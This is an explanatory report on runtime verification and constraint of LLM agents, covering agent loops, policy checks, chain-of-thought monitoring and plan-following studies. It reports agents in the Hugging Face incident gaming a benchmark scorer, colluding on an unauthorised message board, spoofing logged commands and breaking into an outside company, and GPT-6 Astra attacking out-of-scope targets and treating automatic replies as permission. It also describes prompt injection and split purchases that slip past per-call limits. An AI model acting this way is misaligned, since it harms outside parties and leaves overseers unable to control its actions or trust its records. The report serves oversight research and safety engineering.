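# Can an LLM agent's planning and reasoning be verified or constrained while it runs?

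## How agents plan, and what a runtime check can examine

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. A tool can do almost anything a program can, such as query a database, run a shell command, make a payment or send an email. The orchestrator, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around the model that passes it tasks, runs its tool calls and determines what happens next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare and customer service among the fields where agents already work. Some of what agents do in these fields, such as making an unauthorised payment, is irreversible.

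An ordinary business program carries out steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent starts from a goal, which the model divides into subgoals and steps. This is called goal decomposition, and a plan here means a decomposition written down before the agent carries it out. Two runs on the same task may take different steps in a different order, so there is no single behaviour to verify beforehand, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. The remaining option is to check or restrict the agent while it runs, which depends first on what the loop exposes.

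### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. Other agents follow much the same loop.

1. The user types a goal. The orchestrator adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which also holds standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and a description of what the agent may do on this machine.
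2. The orchestrator sends the prompt to the model. The model may generate a chain of thought, meaning reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action, and somewhere in this stretch the goal turns into steps. The orchestrator takes no part in it.
3. The model's output contains either a final message or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments. Now the orchestrator has something definite in hand. It can run the call, refuse it or ask a person.
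4. The orchestrator runs the call and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The orchestrator sends the longer prompt back, and the model generates again in the light of the result, which may mean a changed plan. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent software, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. The example has no separate planning step, so anyone who wanted to know the agent's plan would have to infer it from its tool calls.

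Sometimes the orchestrator receives the plan as structured data. In Codex, this happens when the model calls a tool named "update_plan". Developers can't count on this everywhere. According to Anthropic's page on task tracking, the company's newer models work through multi-step tasks without a written to-do list, and the list tools are off for those models unless the developer switches them on. The models still break tasks into steps, but the orchestrator may never receive those steps.

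The orchestrator may not get readable reasoning either. In Bolin's example, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block. Codex sends the block back with its next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. The orchestrator does reliably have the execution trace, the ordered record of the tool calls it ran, with their arguments and results. The trace matters most for a model-agnostic orchestrator, one built to work with models from any provider without access to their weights or training, because it can't assume that the next model will supply a plan or readable reasoning.

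Even the trace has gaps, since it may show only a single shell command when that command starts a script that does fifty things. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write code could call a service directly and bypass the layer meant to intercept its calls. They treat full interception as an assumption about the environment, so someone has to ensure that it holds.

Step 4 also exposes the agent to prompt injection, because the orchestrator appends tool results to the same prompt that holds the user's goal. If somebody has hidden instructions in a web page, a file or an email, the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. In a scenario from Kaptein and colleagues, a customer service agent opens a support ticket, finds instructions planted there, and discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering questions about accounts are both part of the agent's job. The disclosure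 is a breach because of the sequence of actions and who supplied the instruction.

### Access control, verification and constraint

Access control settles whether a given agent may use a given tool. To show how little of the situation this takes in, Kaptein and colleagues write a general runtime policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose value is the probability that the next action breaks the policy. A is the agent's identity, P the path so far (the completed steps with their inputs and outputs), s\* the proposed action with its input, and Σ a record shared across all the organisation's agents. Access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of s\*. The value is 0 if that type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. An agent that may read a database and may send email has everything it needs to leak the database, and a rule of this kind gives the same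 value for the leak as for ordinary work.

Real permission systems are often somewhat finer-grained than this. Anthropic's, for instance, can allow only shell commands that begin with a particular word. Such a rule depends on the call's arguments, but still not on the path the agent took to reach the call.

Verifying means deciding whether a plan, a reasoning step or a run meets a criterion, while constraining means making some plans or steps impossible. Dantas and colleagues divide the research in the same way, into work that observes and reports violations and work that intervenes, and they note that papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". The same test can serve either purpose. If the orchestrator applies it before a call runs and refuses calls that fail, the test constrains the agent. If the test runs on the logs afterwards, it can only raise an alarm. A company that rents an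 agent and receives only its logs can only check for violations afterwards.

An instruction in the prompt makes an agent less likely to break a rule but doesn't make it impossible. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example from a shop's refund desk, where refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds. A scripted customer pushes the agent to send the money elsewhere. Agents running on frontier models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the policy even though it was in their instructions. The paper's system, Agent-C, attaches a precondition to the refund tool, so that a program compares the requested payment method with the one on record for that order before the call goes through.

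A runtime check requires a specification, which is a rule about calls or their order that a program can check. A run conforms if it breaks none of the specifications, but a conforming run may have achieved nothing. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents on transactional tasks in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication, but the mechanism is plausible. According to Anthropic, a refused call comes back to the model as a tool result, and the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

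### A $24,000 order in three parts

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for purchases above $10,000. An employee asks the company's agent to buy 24 laptops at $1,000 each. Within an hour, the agent places three $8,000 orders with one supplier, each for eight laptops. The agent has permission to use the ordering tool and every order is under the limit, but the company has spent $24,000 without a manager's approval.

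A check on each call receives one order at a time, so it compares 8,000 with the limit of 10,000 and correctly passes all three orders. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies this class of failure. In one example, an agent makes three $90 purchases when the limits are $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The paper argues that making such a check more accurate would not help, because no single step contains the evidence. Most of its authors are affiliated with a vendor, and it offers illustrations but no measurements, though this particular point doesn't need measurements because it follows from what the check receives.

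Splitting a purchase gets around a per-transaction cap only if the check doesn't track earlier payments. *AESP (2026)*, a proposed payment protocol for agents, tests each payment against a per-transaction cap and then against running budget totals. It reserves the amount in the same step so that simultaneous requests can't all pass against the same remaining budget. If a purchasing agent with a running limit of $10,000 a day places two $8,000 laptop orders in one day, the second fails because it would bring the total to $16,000. The limit would also block the second of two unrelated $8,000 purchases.

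A check over the whole trace can add up all three orders. If it runs after the third order, it can only report the breach, but if it runs on the trace so far before each call, it can hold the second order for approval. Specifying the rule is harder. The company's rule applies to "purchases", so somebody has to decide when three orders are one purchase. Grouping orders by "same supplier, same day" catches this case, but it misses an agent that uses three suppliers and flags three departments that each independently needed eight laptops. Kurady and colleagues list this among the limits of their design, noting that the check adds up the wrong set if transactions are scattered across aliases or multiple accounts, even when the record is complete. The check also cannot recompute anything from evidence that an earlier step deleted.

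Suppose the agent must submit a plan before it acts. The reviewer might be a person, a program or an LLM judge (a language model used to assess another model's plan, reasoning or action). If the plan lists three orders of $8,000, the reviewer can object before any money moves, which is an advantage over reviewing the trace. But a plan that reads "compare suppliers, order the laptops, file the invoices" is also accurate and doesn't reveal the split. The agent may also not have decided to split the order yet. It may first try a single order for $24,000 and divide it only after being refused for lack of approval.

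Reading the chain of thought could show why the agent placed three orders, which no other check can do. The text might say "separate orders will avoid the approval delay". Or it might show that the supplier ships at most eight laptops per order, or that a prompt injection on the supplier's page told the agent to order in small batches. The three orders would look identical and break the rule in each case, but the company would want to respond very differently. This check works only if the orchestrator can read the reasoning text, the text mentions a reason, and that reason is the one that led the agent to place the orders.

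### Four tiers of access to reasoning

"The model's reasoning" can mean several things, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, complain that researchers draw conclusions from them as if they were interchangeable. They set out four tiers, ordered by closeness to the model's computation:

- Tier I is the internal computation: the activations inside the network and the causal pathways through them. Studying it takes access to the model itself.
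- Tier II is the raw reasoning text, the tokens the model generates before its final answer.
- Tier III is a processed version of that text, summarised, filtered or compressed, which a provider releases in its place.
- Tier IV is the explanation that a user reads in an interface or a report.

Each step down the list can lose or add information. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A user-facing explanation may be written for clarity or persuasion instead of fidelity. In the laptop case, "ordering the laptops in batches" would be a fair summary of the paragraph, but it would leave out the part that mattered, which was avoiding the manager. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Li and colleagues ran experiments on only the first two tiers and left the gaps between the others to later work.

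They also separate four properties that people often confuse. Visibility means only that an observer can see some of the reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Localisability means that a researcher with Tier I access can find a compact mechanism inside the model and change the behaviour predictably by intervening on it. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect a given property of the agent's behaviour from the available evidence. So the laptop agent's text could be visible but leave out the approval rule, or it could faithfully describe a split that the monitor fails to recognise as a breach.

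### Forrester's five tests

In August 2026 Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* put the general complaint to corporate buyers. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, argues that most enterprises govern the systems around their agents (credentials, logs, approval steps) and leave the agents' own decisions ungoverned. With an agent bought from a third party the position is worse, since it may expose neither its plan nor its actions. The post offers five tests of a company's controls:

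- Intent preservation. The cap is $1,000 per transaction, and the agent makes a $5,000 payment as five transfers.
- Aggregation awareness. An agent with permission to look up individual customers retrieves 200 records one by one and compiles a database that no user may export.
- Cross-agent awareness. Policy allows one contact per customer per day, and five agents each make one.
- Oversight integrity. An agent asks a manager to approve a vendor, gives three points in the vendor's favour, and omits pending litigation and a failed quality audit.
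- Goal preservation. A user asks for the cheapest compliant cloud host. The agent starts to weigh speed of deployment and recommends one that costs 40% more.

Forrester considers all of these unsolved. For the first three that seems too strong. They are problems of counting, and they yield to a program that keeps the right totals, provided somebody has named the right unit to count. Forrester itself describes products that tie payments to an invoice number and accept only one payment against it, with no need to understand the agent's plan. (The laptop orders would produce three invoices, so there the key would have to be the employee's request.)

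Counting can't settle the fourth test, because whether a lawsuit belongs in the summary is a matter of judgement, and it can be left out without bias. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance file that passes through several accurate summaries. The original contained five facts relevant to the decision, but the underwriter receives only one of them and approves. They propose keeping the original submission and deriving the decision from it again, which they admit takes nearly as much work as making the decision without automation. Adding more human approvals has a different problem. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may approve almost automatically.

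In the fifth test, the agent used only permitted sources and took only authorised actions, and its recommendation is defensible when considered by itself. A person or program can find the fault only by comparing the recommendation with what the user asked for.

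## Goals that widen during a task: the Hugging Face incident and tests of authorised scope

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further from their task than the agent in Forrester's last test, which recommends an overpriced cloud host. While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An internal research model took most of these actions, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests.

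*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account of how the agents got from the task to the break-in. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up without permission. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

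### From a flag to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said that only the specified vulnerability would count, but the benchmark's creators estimate that, by accident, about 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. One agent worked out that its vulnerability could never reveal the flag, because the target discards the relevant output, and it posted a request for help.

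Wijk and colleagues' account gives roughly this chain of subgoals:

1. Capture the flag with the specified vulnerability.
2. If that is impossible, get the flag some other way. Within hours, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could compute the right one for any task.
3. Make the flag look honestly earned. The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by another route.
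4. Find out how the scorer works, in order to fool it.
5. Get into Hugging Face, where records of other ExploitGym runs might contain clues about the scorer.

Each subgoal makes sense as a means to the one before it. But the third rested on a mistake, because OpenAI's set-up had no such check on transcripts. The agents could have submitted their computed flags at step 2 and received a perfect score without the break-in.

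Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. The later explanation fits the rest of the incident better, since many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

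The decomposition also spread across agents. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the research of an earlier one, divided it into workstreams and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 runs that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others. An agent that gives up its own flag for the group has replaced its goal rather than widened it. The agents may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this, but the investigation didn't cover training.

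A check that compared each step with the task as OpenAI set it would have had several chances to flag a problem here. Every step looks reasonable if it is compared only with the previous subgoal.

### What the recorded reasoning added

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, which is Tier II in Li and colleagues' scheme. Tool calls alone would have shown that agents entered Hugging Face's systems and copied data, but Wijk and colleagues needed the reasoning text and the messages to trace the attack back to the scorer. The reasoning text showed that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the shared project and were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part.

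In one respect the reasoning was better evidence than the execution trace. Some agents made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. In one transcript, a command that should have printed a certain word printed another, and the agent noted in its next reasoning step that the spoof had worked. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning text, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. So even the trace is reliable only if the agent can't tamper with the software that records its calls.

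Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators say they noticed no deliberate distortion but can't exclude it.

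All of this came too late to stop the attack, which wound down on 12 and 13 July. The investigators arrived on 29 July. Most of the leading agents stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations, worked on the security flaw it had found and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day the agents were communicating again. The repair dealt with one route but did not change the impossible tasks or how the agents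 responded to them.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, and it plans to monitor the chain of thought more. The claim is plausible, and Wijk and colleagues also think the disabled classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous cyber activity, would probably have stopped many of the actions. But they did not test this, and recognising an attack in retrospect is easier than stopping it as it happens without also blocking a lot of legitimate security work.

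### AISI's tests of authorised scope

One incident can't show how often agents exceed their authorised scope. In July, agents also targeted systems outside a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events in that incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved a different company's model. AISI then built a simulation to measure the behaviour.

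*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent receives a hard security challenge, a list of the networks that are in scope, and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appears to have been left on by accident, but nothing is connected, and other language models invent the results of every tool call. The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. They counted how often the agent carried an attack on an outside target through to its last stage, successfully or not.

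GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs hit the 200-turn limit while the agent was still at an earlier stage, so the rates might have been higher with more turns.

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had produced the behaviour most often in early testing. Astra frequently reasoned about whether the outside target was in scope. Sometimes it classified the target as out of scope and attacked anyway. Its stated justifications included that the attack was harmless by design, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other option was left.

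Astra also asked for permission, which the two older models never did. In 82% of these runs, it asked the operator at least once about a specific action. No operator was present, and the orchestrator answered every question with the same automatic line, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, and in some of those its reasoning had already identified the message as automatic. This is a fault in the orchestrator as much as in the model. The line is a default in a widely used testing framework, meant to keep unattended runs going. If the orchestrator had instead refused the action or paused until a person replied, Astra's questions would have worked as a check without anyone needing to read the chain of thought.

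Then the researchers added one sentence to the user's message: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Both figures come from the ten worst scenarios, so they can't be compared with the 29.2%, and nobody has measured the sentence's effect across all 100.

These numbers are harder to interpret because the tests were simulated. Astra's reasoning often included doubts about whether its surroundings were real, and at times it gave their unreality as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have driven some of the attacks and part of the rise from one model to the next, but they also suspect that it was sometimes an excuse. Astra once called a string fake on the grounds that it was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably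 real. The researchers' tools for finding such statements sometimes missed them in full transcripts because Astra's reasoning reads differently from that of earlier models, which is one sign that its reasoning has become harder to monitor.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security vendor, quotes OpenAI as saying that in its own test Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's tests, Astra did so more often than Sol. AISI looked for situations that would provoke the behaviour, so its rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. They do show that a score of zero on one set of tasks is poor grounds for trusting a model to stay in scope on another.

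In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Italian technology site Punto Informatico links the decision to the behaviour AISI found.

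### An unclear boundary or a disregarded one?

The agents may have exceeded their authorised scope because the prompt didn't define it fully. In one of AISI's published scenarios, the prompt lists two networks as in scope, and the agent's own network and the scoring machine as out of scope. The internet is on neither list. An agent that takes "out of scope" to mean only what is on the second list has some basis for going online, and one of Astra's reasons was that "nobody forbade it". Its requests for permission also suggest that it treated the question as unsettled. The best evidence for this explanation is that adding one sentence to close the gap in the wording reduced the attacks from 26 to 4.

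The other possibility is that the agents understood the boundary and crossed it anyway. Four attacks remained after the gap was closed. Before that, Astra had sometimes attacked targets it had placed out of scope itself, which unclear wording can't explain. The Hugging Face agents also knew that the attack was outside their task, and they put enormous effort into getting around an instruction they had understood.

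Impossible tasks probably make agents more likely to exceed their authorised scope, but AISI doubts that they are the whole cause. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that some agents in AISI's July incident went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

The added sentence doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because it both gives the agent information and stresses the rule by repeating it. An agent that had understood the boundary all along might give it more weight after a second mention. A control that repeated the original scope in stronger words, without closing the gap, would help to tell the explanations apart. On the current evidence, both causes seem to contribute, though I would be wrong about that if such a control had no effect.

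The practical answer for someone who runs agents is much the same either way. A closed list of permitted targets takes one sentence to write and appears to prevent most violations, but not all, so something outside the model has to enforce the same list. Scope is easier to specify than the purchasing rule in the laptop case, because a program can compare a network address with a list. That comparison is only as reliable as the orchestrator's information about where a command will connect.

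### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers had studied a slower version of the problem before these incidents. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions), then pressured them towards a competing goal while they traded stocks in a simulation. Every model drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a tendency to continue patterns already in the text, which grew as the context got longer.

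*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same trading simulation. They mostly kept to their goals, even under adversarial pressure, but many drifted when they took over a run from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this inherited drift. A model's general tendency to rank the system prompt above later instructions poorly predicted whether it would resist.

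AISI's runs also began with a summary of earlier work, but its suggested next steps contained no mention of the attack. Astra also went out of scope in a separate set of scenarios that had no such summary. So inherited drift is not enough to explain Astra's behaviour in AISI's tests. Such drift matters more when a model-agnostic orchestrator switches models mid-task, because the history it passes to the second model may include the first model's departures from the goal.

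## Plans that agents declare and do not follow

An agent can pursue the same goal throughout a task and still abandon the plan it wrote for reaching it. If a manager approves the purchasing agent's plan to buy 24 laptops in a single order, the approval means little unless the agent then places a single order. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents carry out the steps they declared, and tests whether a different kind of orchestrator can hold them to those steps.

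The study draws on two older designs. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternates written thoughts with actions, so it plans as it goes and can revise the plan after every result. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to devise a plan first and then carry it out, to stop it from skipping steps in problems such as school arithmetic, where it had no tools and no environment that could disrupt the plan. The reason for ReAct's success is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, to prompt examples that closely resembled the task rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions.

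### Three conditions and four planning modes

Oota and colleagues used three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks: ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified (bug reports from real software projects), and Mind2Web and WebArena, which consist of tasks on websites. None of the models is among today's strongest, so the results may not carry over to those. Each model worked under three conditions:

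- No plan. The model receives the task and acts one step at a time, as in ReAct.
- A plan in the prompt. The model chooses a planning mode and writes a plan. The orchestrator adds the plan to the prompt of the same step-by-step executor, the component that carries out the task. Nothing holds the model to the plan.
- Planning-as-Routing. The model names a planning mode, and a router, which is a fixed program with no model in it, sends the task to an executor written for that mode.

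The model can choose from four modes:

- Predefined: write the whole plan before starting and follow it without changes.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result, and revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- Hierarchical: divide the goal into subgoals and those into smaller ones, then pass the smallest pieces to workers and combine their results.
- Search: write up to four competing plans and run each from a fresh copy of the environment. An LLM judge then picks the best run, using criteria it wrote from the task alone.

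### A verifier that tolerates extra actions

Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based verifier to check whether agents followed a plan in the prompt. It discards any text in the plan that describes no action, then tries to match each remaining step to one of the agent's actions. A run passes only if every scorable step has a match and the matches come in the declared order, with any number of other actions between them.

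This tolerance makes sense for household chores. One agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It found the mug on the second countertop it visited and did the rest as planned, so the extra stop is no reason to fail the run.

But the verifier can also pass a run that contains actions nobody planned. If the laptop agent's plan says "order the laptops", one of its three orders matches the step and the other two count as extra actions. An agent that carried out its whole plan and also emailed the customer database to a stranger would pass too. The verifier also doesn't check whether the matched actions succeeded.

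Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use a stricter measure. They studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent whose standing instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it, and validate the patch. Their compliance score is

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur. POC is the share that first occur in the right relative order. PPF is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan, the run or both. If an agent completes all four planned phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention, PPC and POC are 1 and PPF is 4/5. The run would pass the other verifier, but here it scores about 0.93.

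Even this measure would miss a lot that matters for security. It counts inspecting any file as part of finding the code, so an agent could read a file of passwords without lowering its score.

People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs for Oota and colleagues and agreed on 71. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. It therefore agrees with a person about as often as a second person would, but its percentages are rough.

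### How often the plan survived

With the plan only in the prompt, most runs departed from it. The abstract says that 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks kept the declared structure. The full results vary more. Gemma-4 kept it in just 12.1% of its SWE-bench runs, which the abstract's range leaves out. On WebArena, the fourth benchmark, the figures go from 42.2% for Qwen3.6 to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4. (The paper's prose gives 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, which doesn't agree with its own table.)

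Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Part of this decline comes from the scoring rule, because a single missing step fails the run. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would pass about a third of the time on a five-step plan and a tenth of the time on a ten-step plan. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web decline at roughly that rate. Gemma-4's drop on ALFWorld, from 50% to 5% with about two more steps, is much too steep for the scoring rule alone to explain.

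Agents were especially unlikely to follow hierarchical plans. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 followed 0.8% of them, compared with 49.4% of its sequential plans. The hierarchical plans were also more than twice as long, so it's hard to tell whether the hierarchy or the length caused the difference.

Some of these departures were probably good decisions. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans on ALFWorld used sequential mode, which explicitly allows the agent to revise its remaining steps, but the verifier compares the run with the original plan. In one run, an agent had planned to deliver a pillow to the sofa and then look for a second one, but both pillows turned out to be on the same armchair, so searching again would have been pointless. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent misbehaved, but much better evidence that a reviewer who approved the original plan did not approve what happened.

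### Order "by construction"

In a routed run, the orchestrator holds the plan. In predefined mode, for example, it sends the model step 1, waits for that step to end and then sends step 2, so the steps can't go out in the wrong order. Oota and colleagues say this establishes the order "by construction", and they didn't apply their verifier to routed runs.

The guarantee covers the steps the orchestrator dispatches, but not what the model does with them. The published ALFWorld and SWE-bench prompts for the predefined, hierarchical and search executors call the planned step (or, in search, the candidate plan) a "HINT" and tell the model to ignore it if the task needs something else. The model could receive "take the mug" and open the fridge instead, and the record of dispatched steps would still match the plan. The sequential prompts don't include this instruction, but they don't block actions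 outside the current step either.

This weakens the paper's main comparison, because the 22–45% figure describes what agents did, while the guarantee for routed runs describes what the orchestrator sent them. Running the verifier on the actions in routed runs would have made the comparison fair. An orchestrator could provide a stronger guarantee by offering the model only the tools that belong to the current step, but this would also block sensible detours.

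Routed agents also left many plans unfinished. In hierarchical mode on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 planned nearly 14 steps per task and completed about two. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of runs. It still fixed 44% of bugs in this mode, its highest rate on the benchmark, so nearly all of those fixes came from runs that did not finish the plan.

None of this shows that the plan was right. A router would dispatch three $8,000 laptop orders in sequence if the plan called for them. Catching the problem in advance would require checking the plan's contents, by review or by formal verification. General impressions of a plan's quality don't help much. An LLM judge that saw only the goal, the tools and the plan rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and its ratings hardly correlated with success (0.18 at most). DeepSeek-V4's plans in the prompt averaged 2.84, with 48% of tasks solved, while its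 search plans averaged 2.53, with 91% solved. In ALFWorld, the agent can't tell where objects are until it looks, so a sensible plan can still send it to the wrong cupboard. Checking whether a plan contains a forbidden step is easier than predicting whether the plan will succeed.

### Gains in task success

According to the abstract, executors matched to the planning mode raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 0.36 to 0.44. Both pairs of figures are for DeepSeek-V4, and the higher figure comes from forcing its best single mode on every task. When the model chose the mode itself, the gains were smaller:

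| Benchmark (DeepSeek-V4) | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Routed, model chooses the mode | Routed, best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 (search) |

Search gets three or four attempts at each task, which gives it an advantage. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the no-plan agent three times and let the same judge choose among the results. On ALFWorld this raised success only to 0.53, so repetition explains little of the 0.92. On SWE-bench success reached 0.41, only 0.03 below the hierarchical mode. That mode also generally uses more tokens and model calls than the step-by-step agent, so the SWE-bench gain is not strong evidence for routing.

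Search also depends on being able to start over. A benchmark can reset a simulated kitchen, but a company can't place three laptop orders and keep the best one. Where actions are irreversible, an agent would need a faithful simulation to test the candidates.

### Choosing the mode

The models were poor at choosing a mode for each task. In 11 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, the model's choices did worse than using the best single mode throughout. Oota and colleagues also shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, 5,000 times. The real choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations tested this way. The models chose some modes more often than others but showed no sign of fitting the mode to the task.

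Letting the model think before choosing didn't reliably help, and it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 0.72 to 0.66. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt then raised it to 0.81, but on the other three benchmarks examples never added more than about 0.05.

Choosing modes better might not help much anyway. Three attempts with the best single mode scored within 0.03 of a perfect choice among single runs of all four modes. The simplest course is to test the modes on the kind of work the agent will do and use the best one throughout. A model-agnostic orchestrator would need to repeat the test for each model, because search was the best mode on ALFWorld for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 but the worst of the four for Gemma-4.

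### Reminders, and the cost of a bad plan

Repeating the plan to the agent uses far fewer resources than routing. When Liu and colleagues put SWE-agent's plan back into the prompt every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. Compliance with the plan rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped mostly by refocusing the agents on the task.

Removing the plan lowered success for every model, whereas Oota and colleagues found that a plan in the prompt made little difference. One likely reason is that SWE-agent's plan is a standard workflow that people wrote and that may have been in the models' training data, while the agents in Oota and colleagues' study had to write their own.

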